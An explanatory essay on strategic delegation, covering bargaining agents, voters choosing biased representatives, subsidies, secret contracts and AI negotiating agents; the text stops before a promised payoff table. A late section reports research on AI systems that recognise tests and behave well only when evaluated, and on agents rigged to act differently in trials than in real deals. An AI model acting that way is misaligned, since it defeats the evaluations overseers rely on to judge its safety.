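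Negotiations mostly did not break down, though in theory they could have. By the late rounds, players in both versions with commitments earned almost 100% of the available money, while some responders in the ordinary ultimatum game still rejected low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think that people wanted both sides to have equal opportunities, and rewarded or punished each other for how they used their commitments.

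An even split was an obvious compromise in that experiment because both players knew how much there was to divide. In the sale of a house or a business, the two sides may not know how much there is to share and may disagree about what is fair. Experience may not make them more careful either. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose a demand and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the demand credible. But responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had already committed to, so the risk of deadlock did not restrain them.

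## Do voters and governments choose representatives more extreme than themselves?

Voters can't negotiate a treaty or pass a national budget in person. They elect people to deal with other voters' representatives, so an election is the first stage of a delegation game. It is also a firmer commitment than many contracts, because voters who regret their choice usually have to wait for the next election. In most economic models of this situation, voters do better if they elect someone who does not share their views. Often this is someone who cares less than they do about the issue being negotiated, rather than a hawk or a zealot.

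### A treaty between two countries

Suppose two neighbouring countries can build a flood barrier that costs 80 and is worth 60 to each. Their delegates divide the cost so that their net gains, by their own valuations, are equal, as in the equal split from the previous section. Faithful delegates pay 40 each, and each country gains 20.

Now the voters in one country elect a delegate who values the barrier at only 30. The two delegates' valuations add up to 90, which is 10 more than the cost, so each delegate gets a surplus of 5. The first country's delegate pays 25 and the other pays 55. Voters in the first country still value the barrier at 60, so they gain 35, while the other country gains 5. If both countries elect a delegate who values the barrier at 30, the valuations add up to only 60, which is less than the cost of 80, and there is no treaty.

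| | Other country elects faithful | Other country elects lukewarm |
|---|---|---|
| **You elect faithful** | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| **You elect lukewarm** | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

This is again a game of Chicken. If both electorates randomise, each elects the lukewarm candidate three times in four, so the treaty fails more than half the time and each country gains 8.75 on average instead of 20.

A smaller bias may do no harm. If both countries elect people who value the barrier at 40, those two can just barely agree to build it. Each country pays 40 and gains 20, as with faithful delegates. But if the cost rises to 90, they will abandon the project, even though it is worth 120 to the two countries together and faithful delegates would have built it. Voters often choose a government before they know which treaties it will negotiate, or at what cost, so they can't set the bias this precisely.

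### Treaties on pollution

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that voters have a reason to support candidates less green than themselves. A government that cares little about pollution will pollute freely if treaty talks fail, so the other country has to concede more to get it to sign. Segendorff's agents with full authority had the same kind of leverage. When pollution harms every country equally wherever it comes from, the elected politicians pay no attention to the environment at all, and the treaty they sign achieves nothing.

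Voters may therefore be better off if their governments can't negotiate. Buchholz and colleagues show that, with no talks to prepare for, voters may elect greener politicians, pollution can do less damage, and the median voter (the one with half the electorate on either side of her) can end up with a higher payoff.

That conclusion depends on the set-up. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* covers two countries that differ from each other and cannot make side payments. Voters in one country strategically elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect a less green one. The treaty still cuts pollution by more than the countries would have without it.

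### Taxes and shared budgets

When governments compete for investment, a biased representative can help both sides. In *The Politics of 1992* (1990, published in a journal in 1992), Persson and Tabellini asked how capital taxes would change once Europe's internal market made capital more mobile. A country that taxes capital more heavily than its neighbour loses some of that capital, so governments undercut each other.

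A tax rate works much like a price in the earlier model of price competition between firms. A voter who wants capital taxed knows that a government with her own views will be tempted to cut the rate once in office. She does better by electing someone who favours the tax more than she does, such as someone who owns less capital. The neighbouring government then expects a higher rate and raises its own. Persson and Tabellini find that this offsets part but not all of the fall in tax rates. If the countries are alike, the median voters in both gain, at the expense of citizens who own a lot of capital.

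The direction can reverse when the countries differ. According to *Strategic delegation in asymmetric tax competition*, under some conditions the decisive voter may choose a policymaker who owns a larger share of the country's capital than she does.

Voters who share a budget with another district have a different reason to elect representatives more extreme than themselves. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008) reviews a model by Besley and Coate (2003) in which two districts send representatives who maximise their own joint utility. Suppose a common tax pays for local roads and parks in both districts, and each median voter would like 20% of income to be spent on them. (Her payoff is 0.8 times the logarithm of her income after tax plus 0.2 times the logarithm of local spending.) The other district pays half the bill for her district's roads and parks, so she elects someone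 who wants to spend more than she does. In equilibrium, both districts elect representatives who want to spend a third of income, and a third is spent, although both median voters would have preferred 20%.

The distortion arises because the representatives are willing to accommodate each other. If whichever one held power did as he liked, a voter could do no better than to elect someone who shared her tastes. The distortion also disappears if the districts are alike and each benefits as much from the other's roads as from its own.

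Cheikbossian (2015) adds that when each district sets its own spending, voters may elect a representative more conservative or more liberal than themselves, depending on whether the districts' public goods are substitutes or complements. In a central legislature, spending can be too low or too high, depending largely on how the districts share the costs.

### How the voting rule reverses the bias

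Harstad tried to explain why economists disagreed about the direction of the bias. Those who study bargaining, from Schelling onwards, expect voters to choose someone reluctant, who can hold out for a better deal. Many who study legislatures expect them to choose an enthusiast, because whoever assembles a majority looks for the members who need the least persuading.

A simplified version of his argument has three districts and a project that costs 90 and is worth 60 to each. Under unanimity, the three delegates share the cost so that their own net gains are equal. Under majority rule, two delegates make the third district pay 40, the assumed legal maximum, and split the remaining 50 so that their own net gains are equal. Each delegate wants the partner who values the project most, since that partner will pay more. The table gives one district's true gain when the other two send faithful delegates.

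| Its delegate values the project at | Unanimity | Majority of two |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 34 | 20 |
| 60 (faithful) | 30 | 30 on average |
| 66 | 26 | 32 |

Under unanimity, a district with a reluctant delegate pays 26 instead of 30, and the other delegates cannot leave him out. Under majority rule, they do leave him out, and his district pays 40. A district with a keen delegate pays 28 as part of the majority. With a faithful delegate it would pay 25, but he has only a two in three chance of being included in the majority.

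In Harstad's full model, which has many districts and uncertain project values, voters choose more reluctant delegates as the required majority grows. Better protection for the minority has the same effect, because being outside the majority is less harmful. Voters also choose reluctant delegates when the majority is likely to stay the same whatever the issue, because an enthusiast then has little chance of joining it.

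Harstad also finds that the best voting rule requires less than unanimity. If delegates shared their voters' preferences, unanimity would approve exactly those projects that are worth their cost, as the economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896. But unanimity leads voters to choose reluctant delegates, who turn down good projects. Under the best rule, voters still choose delegates who are a little less keen than they are, and this reluctance exactly offsets the majority's tendency to ignore what its projects cost everyone else.

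Harstad also points out that the minister who negotiates abroad usually makes decisions at home too, which the treaty example leaves out. Voters who elect someone hostile to farm liberalisation to get a better deal in trade talks also get a minister who will liberalise less than they want at home. The more domestic decisions the minister makes, the closer voters will want the minister's views to be to their own.

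### Leaders who are readier for war

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli measure a leader's bias as the ratio of her share of the country's gains from a war to her share of its losses. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs war as the country does, while one with a ratio of 2 gives the gains twice as much weight relative to the losses. The ratio may be above 1 because she would keep more than her share of the spoils or gain power and prestige, and it can be below 1 if she would lose office after a defeat.

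In their main example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes another 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 by fighting, so she never attacks and will pay up to 10 to avoid a war. A leader with bias B expects spoils that she values at 20 × B, against losses of 30, so she wants war if B is above 1.5. She also values a payment at B times its size, and the smallest one that keeps her at peace is

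20 − 30/B.

With a bias of 2 that is 5, and with a bias of 3 it is 10, the most that an unbiased neighbour will pay. If each country chooses between an unbiased leader and one with a bias of 2, their average wealth afterwards is:

| | Rival's leader is unbiased | Rival's leader has a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Your leader is unbiased** | 100, 100 | 95, 105 |
| **Your leader has a bias of 2** | 105, 95 | 90, 90 |

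One country gains by choosing a hawk, and the other then does best to choose an unbiased leader and pay to avoid war. Jackson and Morelli prove that an equilibrium without war always exists, and that in every such equilibrium at least one country's leader is biased towards war. There can also be equilibria with war, in which each country chooses an implacable leader because it expects the other to do so, but Jackson and Morelli find these less plausible.

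Wars become more likely when countries choose leaders before they know what a war would be worth. Suppose the spoils of a war could be 40 or 60, and one country chooses its leader first. A leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 if the spoils are 40, but she goes to war if they are 60, because no unbiased neighbour would pay what she demands. A leader with a bias of 2 always keeps the peace, and collects 5 if the spoils are 40 and 10 if they are 60. If the chance of 40 is above 80%, the country does better on average with the more warlike leader, even though she brings up to a one in five chance of a war that leaves both countries poorer on average.

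A country that could not extract payments would have no reason to choose a hawkish leader. Jackson and Morelli therefore suggest that enforceable peace treaties may indirectly cause some wars. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war.

These results fit awkwardly with Jackson and Morelli's suggestion, based on the same model, that democracies rarely fight each other because their leaders are less biased than dictators. In the model, two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that avoids war. But citizens choose the leader in a democracy, and the model gives them a reason to choose a hawk. Peace between democracies might mean that these hawks are mild enough for their neighbours to buy off, or that voters don't choose leaders this way.

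A president who appoints a hawk to negotiate has a weaker commitment than voters who elect one. Malis (2024) notes that the president directs American foreign policy appointees and can usually remove them at will. Anyone who claims that such an appointment strengthens the president's bargaining position abroad has to explain why other governments would believe that the appointee will get his way.

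### Export subsidies

A government can also distort a firm's incentives. In the quantity model, an owner gained by making her manager act as if a unit cost 3/8 instead of 1/2. A government can give a whole firm the same incentive with a subsidy of 1/8 per unit. James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed this argument for export subsidies in 1985. In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm sell only to a third country, so neither government has to consider its own consumers.

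With the same numbers as before, the results for the home country are:

| | No subsidies | Only the home country subsidises | Both subsidise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per unit | 0 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Home firm's profit, with the subsidy | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Cost to home taxpayers | 0 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Home country's net gain | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.020 |

In the bottom row, governments face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the owners. If both subsidise, buyers in the third country get most of the benefit.

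Firms gain from a subsidy race that costs both countries money. Each firm earns 0.040 when both governments subsidise, compared with 0.028 when neither does. An owner who distorts her manager's pay can reduce his salary to compensate, but here the firms keep the subsidy. An export subsidy is therefore poor evidence of strategic delegation, since lobbying by the exporter would produce it too. Trade agreements that limit subsidies help both countries, even if their exporters object.

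The government also needs to know how the firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, a subsidy would lead both to cut prices, and taxing exports would be the better policy, just as owners of price-setting firms wanted less aggressive managers. If the country's citizens own shares in the foreign firm, part of the profit that the subsidy takes from that firm was already theirs.

### Retaliation that nobody can call off

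A leader who has threatened nuclear retaliation may not want to carry it out after an attack, so she needs a way to commit to it beforehand. Schelling described committing to a threat by leaving the decision to a commander with well-known motives. A machine would bind her more firmly than that commander, because nobody could persuade it to reconsider.

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described an extreme case of this kind of delegation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His hypothetical "Doomsday Machine" was a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected a set number of nuclear explosions on American soil. It is a delegate with a very distorted objective and no principal who can overrule it. Kahn thought it would deter very well but argued against building one because a single failure would kill everybody.

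David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system built in the 1980s that could order a retaliatory strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, but the one they built left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which makes no sense if it was meant to deter the Americans. Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that its purpose was to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch at the first uncertain warning, by assuring them of retaliation even if they were killed. On that account, Perimeter was meant to change the Soviet leaders' own behavior in a crisis, so it is not a case of strategic delegation in the sense used here.

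### Experiments with elected delegates

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment modelled on climate negotiations. The researchers divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. Each person had €40, and each country's representative decided how much of its €120 to pay into a common account over ten rounds. If a group collected €360, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they would probably lose it all. A fair share was half of what a country had, and the researchers classified anyone who gave less as selfish.

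Each of the 15 groups played three games. The first representatives were chosen at random, and voters could re-elect or replace them after each game. After the first game, the representatives who kept their jobs had contributed significantly less than those who lost them. After the second game, this difference was no longer significant, but the election winners were significantly more likely than the average player to have pledged to be selfish.

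Selfish representatives earned more than fair ones, partly because the fair ones learned to make up the shortfall. Fair representatives covered it fully in four of the 15 groups in the first game and in ten by the third. This looks like the treaty example, where a lukewarm delegate succeeds because the other side contributes more to avoid ending up with no treaty.

The votes are less clear evidence of strategic delegation, which predicts that a fair-minded voter will choose a selfish representative. Players who had pledged to be fair cast 79% of their votes for fair candidates and 15% for selfish ones, while selfish players cast 71% for selfish candidates and 10% for fair ones. People mostly voted for someone like themselves. That alone could make most representatives at the summit selfish, because majority voting magnifies a lead. If 60% of voters were selfish and were assigned at random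 to countries of three, selfish voters would have a majority in 65% of the countries.

The test doesn't reliably separate selfish voters from strategic ones, though, because Milinski and colleagues classified voters by what they pledged to do if elected. A fair-minded person who wanted a tough representative for strategic reasons might well pledge to be tough herself and would then count as selfish.

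Representing other people may also make someone tougher, however they are chosen. In the first game, 33% of groups reached the target when representatives were chosen at random. Groups of six people who played for themselves, with a target scaled to match, reached it 60% of the time.

People who hold out for a larger share do not always earn more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with opponents who played either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, designed to take more than its share of any gains from cooperation. The extortioners earned more than every person they played, but less than the generous players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even when refusing cost money. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than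 the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and made cooperation collapse in the others. Milinski and colleagues suspect that people gave way in their experiment because standing firm put everybody's money at risk, whereas punishing someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma costs little.

Elected delegates behaved differently in another experiment, reported by Kocher, Tan and Yu (2014) in *Providing global public goods*. Each group elected a delegate who decided how much every member, including herself, would pay towards a good that all the groups shared. Voters mostly chose delegates who treated all the members of their group equally. Cooperation still declined over time, because groups contributed different amounts and delegates cut back when they saw other groups giving less. The groups ended up with almost 50% less than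 they would have had if everyone had been selfish. An outcome that looks like the result of mutual toughness can therefore come from delegates who did not set out to exploit anyone but were willing to cooperate only if others did.

In an experiment by Iris (2015), teams had delegates who contributed on their behalf towards a target that would prevent a shared loss. Delegation reduced contributions only slightly. Messages from teammates reduced them significantly, although the messages did not directly affect anyone's payoff. This was because delegates tended to follow whichever teammate suggested the smaller contribution. A faithful delegate who listened to her most reluctant teammate therefore had much the same effect as an elected delegate who was reluctant herself.

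### Elections outside the laboratory

Some voters seem to deliberately choose parties more extreme than themselves. In *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (2005), the political scientist Orit Kedar argues that people who expect parties to share power also expect bargaining to weaken their own party's positions, so they vote for a party that will pull policy further in their direction. She finds support for this in data from four parliamentary democracies. The incentive is the same as in Besley and Coate's shared budget. However, Kedar studies bargaining between parties at home, and her data don't show that people vote this way to influence foreign governments.

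The evidence on treaties is harder to interpret. If voters elected governments less green than themselves to get better treaty terms, green-minded people would vote for less green parties. Some do, but Melnick (2025) argues that they do so for a domestic reason, backing social democrats instead of the Greens to stop the right from winning. Panel data from the Netherlands, which follow the same people over time, show that voters who leave the Greens mostly go to the social democrats and not to the far right. A researcher could not tell from votes alone whether people wanted a tougher negotiator or a different government at home.

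Weak treaties also have more than one explanation. In a press release on Newswise, the economist Marco Battaglini describes a model in which politicians choose a treaty with voters in mind. If the sanction for breaking the treaty is small, the average voter prefers a less green government, which is more likely to ignore it. If the sanction is somewhat larger, she prefers a greener one. Politicians of either kind improve their chances of re-election by negotiating some version of a weak treaty. Battaglini and his co-author applied the model to 31 environmental agreements from 1976 to 2001 and found that people consider most of them ineffective because nobody can enforce them. Electing reluctant negotiators would also produce weak treaties, so a treaty's weakness is little evidence for either explanation.

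Voters may also like hawks for their own sake, or resent being coerced. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) studies how fairness affects public approval of leaders in a crisis. Leaders have less reason to accept a settlement that seems imposed on them, and the prospect of an unfair one can make them willing to gamble on war. These leaders are tougher than the country's interests alone would justify, although nobody chose them to intimidate an opponent. But the same concern for fairness gives them a reason to limit their demands, whereas voters who were delegating strategically would want as much as the other side would concede. Trager warns that records of real crises can't easily settle the question, because leaders choose which crises to enter.

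Harstad's reversal may be the best way to tell the explanations apart. Someone who likes hawks, or doesn't care much about the climate, will vote the same way whatever rule the elected body uses. A strategic voter will want a reluctant delegate in a body that needs unanimity and may want an enthusiast in one that decides by simple majority. Harstad notes that the EU's Council, where national ministers usually need unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for blocking integration, while the Commission and Parliament, which decide by simple majority, have a reputation for promoting it. This fits his prediction, but the evidence rests on observers' impressions. The ministers in the Council also govern at home, so voters have many reasons for choosing them that have nothing to do with Europe.

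## Does it work if rivals cannot see the agent's instructions?

The main objection to the theory is that rivals can't respond to an objective they can't see, and have no reason to believe a stated objective that the principal could secretly change. Election results and export subsidies are public, but most instructions to a delegate are private. Companies rarely send their managers' contracts to competitors, and clients don't show the other side what they told their lawyers.

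### Secret contracts

Suppose the owners of the two firms that choose quantities each put a weight of 0.8 on profit, but neither firm can see how the other pays its manager. Each manager expects the other firm to produce 1/5. If owner 1 switches to paying her manager on profit alone, firm 2 does not know and still produces 1/5. Firm 1's manager cuts output from 1/5 to 3/20, and the firm's profit rises from 0.0200 to 0.0225.

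Owner 1 would choose a faithful manager whatever she expected firm 2 to produce. Firm 2's output can't depend on a contract that its manager hasn't seen, and a faithful manager earns her the most against that output. The same is true for owner 2, so with secret contracts both owners use faithful managers, and each firm produces 1/6 and earns 0.0278. Secrecy gets these owners out of their Prisoner's Dilemma but leaves their customers worse off. Owners of firms that compete on price would lose from secrecy, because each needs the other firm to see that her manager is soft.

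Katz (1991) made the general argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. As Koçkesen and Ok summarise it, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes whether or not the players can delegate under secret contracts. This is because rivals can't react when a contract changes, even if they guess each other's contracts exactly in equilibrium.

Katz's argument assumes that some contract solves the ordinary problems of hiring someone, that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows this. He thinks these conditions typically fail. If they do, terms that a principal adds for ordinary reasons can also commit the agent. Suppose a firm's costs swing unpredictably and its manager dislikes risk. The owner may pay him based on sales just to shield him from the swings. A rival who knows the industry can work out that she has probably done this, and will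 expect an aggressive manager without seeing the contract.

### Seeing that there is an agent

Koçkesen and Ok show that the responder in their bargaining example can gain from hiring an agent who is paid to refuse low offers, even when the proposer knows he faces an agent but doesn't know the terms of the agent's contract.

Suppose hiring an agent costs the responder $1 in total. If the agent's contract rewarded him for accepting any offer, she would end up with nothing. She could get $1 by playing in person, so she would never pay for such an agent. A proposer who reasons this way will conclude that any agent he meets has the tough contract, and will make a high offer. The responder then keeps $4.

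In another equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because she expects the proposer to make a low offer even if she hires an agent. This equilibrium holds only if a proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the agent has the accommodating contract, as if the responder had hired him by mistake. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible, because people rarely go to the trouble and expense of hiring someone without thinking about it. They prove that, with some restrictions on what players can believe after a surprise, the principal will certainly delegate if hiring is cheap enough and the game has a suitable Nash equilibrium that she prefers.

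Koçkesen and Ok reach a different conclusion from Katz because they change his assumptions. Their proposer can see whether there is an agent, while Katz's principals have no option to play for themselves. Their players also move in turn. The bargaining game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the responder gets $5 by threatening to refuse a low offer. The threat isn't believable if she plays for herself, but the agent makes it believable. When players move in turn, secret contracts can matter even in Katz's framework, and Koçkesen and Ok credit both him and Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) with examples. The quantity game has only one Nash equilibrium, so a secret contract can't make another one believable.

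The inference also works only if the principal could have chosen not to use an agent. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, points out that the owners of large listed companies hardly decide whether to have a chief executive for strategic reasons, so competitors learn nothing from seeing that a company has one.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

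Publishing a contract doesn't help if the principal can privately replace it. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 1/8 because owner 1 pays her manager for sales, she can privately tell him to maximise profit instead and promise to make up any bonus he loses. He then cuts output from 1/4 to 3/16, and her profit rises from 0.031 to 0.035. A rival who expects this will ignore the published contract and produce 1/6.

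Delegation fails in the same way in the bargaining example. If the agent can phone his principal after a low offer, she will agree to pay his fee for accepting it, because otherwise she would get nothing from the proposer and still owe the agent his fee. The proposer expects this call and makes a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok rule this out by assuming that nobody can renegotiate once the game has started, so their result covers contracts that are secret but fixed.

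Published contracts can still have some influence on rivals if renegotiation is difficult. Bester and Sákovics's intermediary preserved part of the seller's advantage because renegotiating took time. Private information can have a similar effect. In *Competing Vertical Structures* (1995), Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied rival principal-agent pairs that could secretly renegotiate their public contracts. They found that a public contract can still influence competitors when the agent knows something that his principal doesn't. The agent can insist on the published terms, and a principal who doesn't know his costs, for example, can't tell how little he would accept to give them up. She may then leave the terms partly in place.

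### Contracts that rivals see imperfectly

A competitor might learn about a contract from a rumour or an outdated document. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game like his. A leader decides whether to push, and a follower then backs off or holds firm. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

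| | Follower backs off | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader does not push** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's choice will back off if the leader pushes and hold firm otherwise, so the leader pushes and gets 4.80 rather than 3.20.

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in 100. If he were certain that the leader was pushing, he would dismiss any contrary report as an error and back off. But then the leader would do better not to push, and would collect 6.40, so this can't be an equilibrium. If he is certain that the leader isn't pushing, he ignores the reports and holds firm, which leaves the leader no reason to push. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the leader gets 3.20, as if the follower had seen nothing. The same problem arises when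 rivals see the choice of delegate with some error.

Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise, as van Damme and Hurkens argued in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997). In one such equilibrium, the leader pushes 99 times in 100. A report that the leader isn't pushing is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to reports. The follower always backs off after a report that the leader is pushing, and about half the time after a report that he isn't. The leader's average payoff is 4.78. In the corresponding equilibrium with a 10% error rate, it is 4.60, so a little noise lowers his payoff only slightly.

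A third equilibrium, also randomised, gives the leader only slightly more than 3.20, so theorists disagreed about which one to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a general method for choosing between equilibria, which selects the one that gives the leader close to 4.80. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they modelled allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

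Huck and Müller's 120 students mostly behaved as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. Each of the three versions of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who met a new opponent in each of five rounds. With a 1% error rate, the number of leaders who pushed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last, and with a 10% error rate it rose from 7 to 14. With no errors it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom. However, the students knew the exact error rate and found out after each round what the leader had actually done, whereas a firm that hears rumours about a competitor's contracts may never learn how reliable the rumours are or whether they were true.

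The randomised equilibrium that preserves the leader's advantage doesn't always exist. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in most games, with any number of players, at least one outcome under perfect observation still approximately holds when there is a little noise. But *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds that this fails when the leader has to buy something essential from a supplier who sets the price. The leader will randomise only if he is indifferent between his options, and the supplier could break that indifference by cutting his price slightly to make sure of the sale. Someone who hires a delegate for a negotiated fee might face the same difficulty.

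Even a perfectly accurate report of an agent's instructions may be useless if rivals must pay to read it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader has a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe him. A follower who is sure what he would find won't pay to look, and a leader nobody checks has no reason to keep his commitment. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes, especially when the mistakes barely reduce their payoffs.

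### A disclosure rule as a test

In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require listed companies to explain how they set their top executives' pay, including which measures they used and what executives would get for meeting each target. Few companies had volunteered such details before, and a study of pay from 1993 to 2003 found that those that did routinely departed from their published plans, so competitors had little reason to trust the plans. The rule made contracts easier to see, and it also made them harder to rewrite because boards now had to explain any departure from their plans.

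If strategic delegation explains sales-based pay, companies should have used more of it once competitors could see it, but only where a tougher manager makes rivals back off. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, finds this pattern. The dissertation version covers 866 companies from 2002 to 2009, with 4,156 yearly observations, and records whether each chief executive had any pay tied to a sales target. Bloomfield sorted industries by whether firms' choices are strategic substitutes or complements. This is hard to do reliably, so he used three measures, and his main results hold for all of them.

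The rule took effect in stages, which helps to separate its effect from those of other events. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others a year later. Before the rule, about 15% of companies in industries with strategic substitutes used sales-based pay. Among companies in these industries with large market shares, the proportion using it rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 for those with December year-ends and stayed the same for the rest, then rose by about 12 points for the rest in 2007. Companies with small market shares changed much less, and Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries with strategic complements.

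Bloomfield found no comparable shift in targets for earnings or cash flow, or in how much of executives' pay was at risk. This is evidence against the explanation that boards were just tidying up their pay plans before shareholders read them, since one would then expect the earnings and cash flow targets to change too. But companies with December year-ends differ from others, and he can't rule out that something else affected the two groups at different times.

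When a company adopted sales-based pay, its production costs were about 5% higher relative to its assets, whether or not it had to disclose the contract. Competitors also seem to have responded. In industries with strategic substitutes, a company's production costs were 2.6% lower when its rivals' sales-based pay that had to be disclosed was one standard deviation higher. There was no such relationship with rivals' sales-based pay overall, which includes undisclosed contracts. These are correlations, since companies don't choose pay at random, but they point the opposite way from the Berlin experiment, where managers refused to back off.

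The published article also reports that production spending rose and profit margins fell after the change, as the quantity model predicts when both owners distort their managers' incentives. The rule, which was meant to inform shareholders, may therefore have cost some of them money.

The evidence suggests that some companies use pay strategically, but fewer than the model predicts. In 2006, only 21% of the companies with larger market shares in industries with strategic substitutes tied their chief executive's pay to sales, compared with 14% of those with smaller shares. Bloomfield's findings might also explain why *Executive compensation in oligopolies* did not confirm the sales model in 2000. Rivals couldn't see most contracts then, so by Katz's argument, owners had little reason to distort them.

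An SEC proposal from May 2026 may soon provide a test in the other direction. It would raise the share of listed companies that can leave out this explanation of pay from 44% to 81%, according to Orrick's *Proposed Filer Status Reforms* (2026). If companies use sales-based pay to send a message to competitors, those that stop disclosing it should stop using it. The test may be weak if the largest companies, which responded most in 2006, still have to disclose.

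### What rivals can see of an AI agent

The other side in a negotiation usually can't see the prompt a user has given her AI agent, so Katz's argument applies and she does best to give the agent a faithful objective. Showing the other side the prompt would achieve little by itself, because she could then run the agent with a different prompt.

A rival also learns little from seeing that someone uses an AI agent. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the proposer infers that the agent is tough because nobody would pay for one that acted just as they would. But people use AI agents to save time, so they would pay a small fee for one that does exactly what they would have done.

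Katz's exception may matter more. Suppose a shop forbids its customer-service agent to give refunds above $50 because customers have learned to talk such agents into large refunds. The shop has no strategic motive and keeps the limit secret. Customers who know why shops set limits may guess that this shop has one and stop pushing for more.

Some AI developers publish rules that they train their models to follow. A competitor can read these rules, and a user can't edit them. If the competitor can also verify which AI model it faces, a rule can commit the user much as an agent that can only cooperate does in Ao and Wu's model. But the same rules apply to everyone who uses the AI model, so a user can only choose among the commitments that developers offer. The rules also describe what the developer intended, which the AI model may not always follow.

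A rival that cannot see an agent's instructions can still learn from its past play. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that this is the usual reason for assuming commitment in models of security patrols, since attackers can watch the patrols repeatedly and learn how often each route is covered. A negotiating agent can build up a record much faster than a person. If it accepted low offers one time in ten, it would refuse 50 in a row only about once in 200 tries. Fifty refusals are therefore good evidence of how the agent has behaved, and a rival that learns from experience can adjust to them. They are poor evidence of how it will behave now if its user rewrote its prompt this morning. The record works as a commitment only if the user would lose more from spoiling it than she would gain by giving way, as with the insurance company that has to think about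 the next accident.

A rival could also test a copy of a software agent before dealing with it, which is impossible with a human delegate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what such tests can show about safety. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or to be a faulty kind that misbehaves in 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is faulty fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a faulty system can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in every test, so passing them is not evidence that the system is safe.

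Kovařík and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that deceive their evaluators. In a negotiation, the user herself has a reason to arrange the deception, for example with an agent that refuses all low offers in trials but accepts them in real deals. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. A trial run can therefore support a commitment only if the agent can't recognise it as a trial and the same agent, with the same instructions, later does the negotiating. Kovařík and colleagues also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update, which HP had set to take effect several months later. Inspecting an agent's prompt and code in advance is unreliable for the same reason if its user can still update them.

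## Should you tell your own AI agent the truth about what you want?

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user can often do better by lying to her own agent about what she wants, even if nobody else sees what she told it. In their model, each user enters her preferences into a learning agent, and the agents then play the same game against each other many thousands of times. Each agent does its best with the preferences it receives, and rivals who never see those preferences can still respond to how the agent behaves.

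### Agents that minimise regret

An agent's regret measures how much better it could have done by sticking to one option. Suppose it earned 150 points in 100 rounds, and its best single option would have earned 200 against the moves its rival made. Its regret is 50, or half a point per round. An agent minimises regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. One common method is multiplicative weights, in which the agent gives every option a weight, raises the weights of options that would have done well in the latest round, and picks options at random in proportion to their weights.

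Regret is calculated as if the rival would have made the same moves however the agent had played, so a regret-minimising agent never sets out to influence its rival. Its user can influence the rival through what she tells the agent. The users therefore play a game of their own, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. Each user chooses a report, the agents play, and each user judges the average result by her true preferences. This is a delegation game with reports instead of contracts.

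### A lie that raises a payoff from 2 to 3

Kolumbus and Nisan's first example is a game in which each side has two options. The payoffs below, with yours listed first, produce the results they report.

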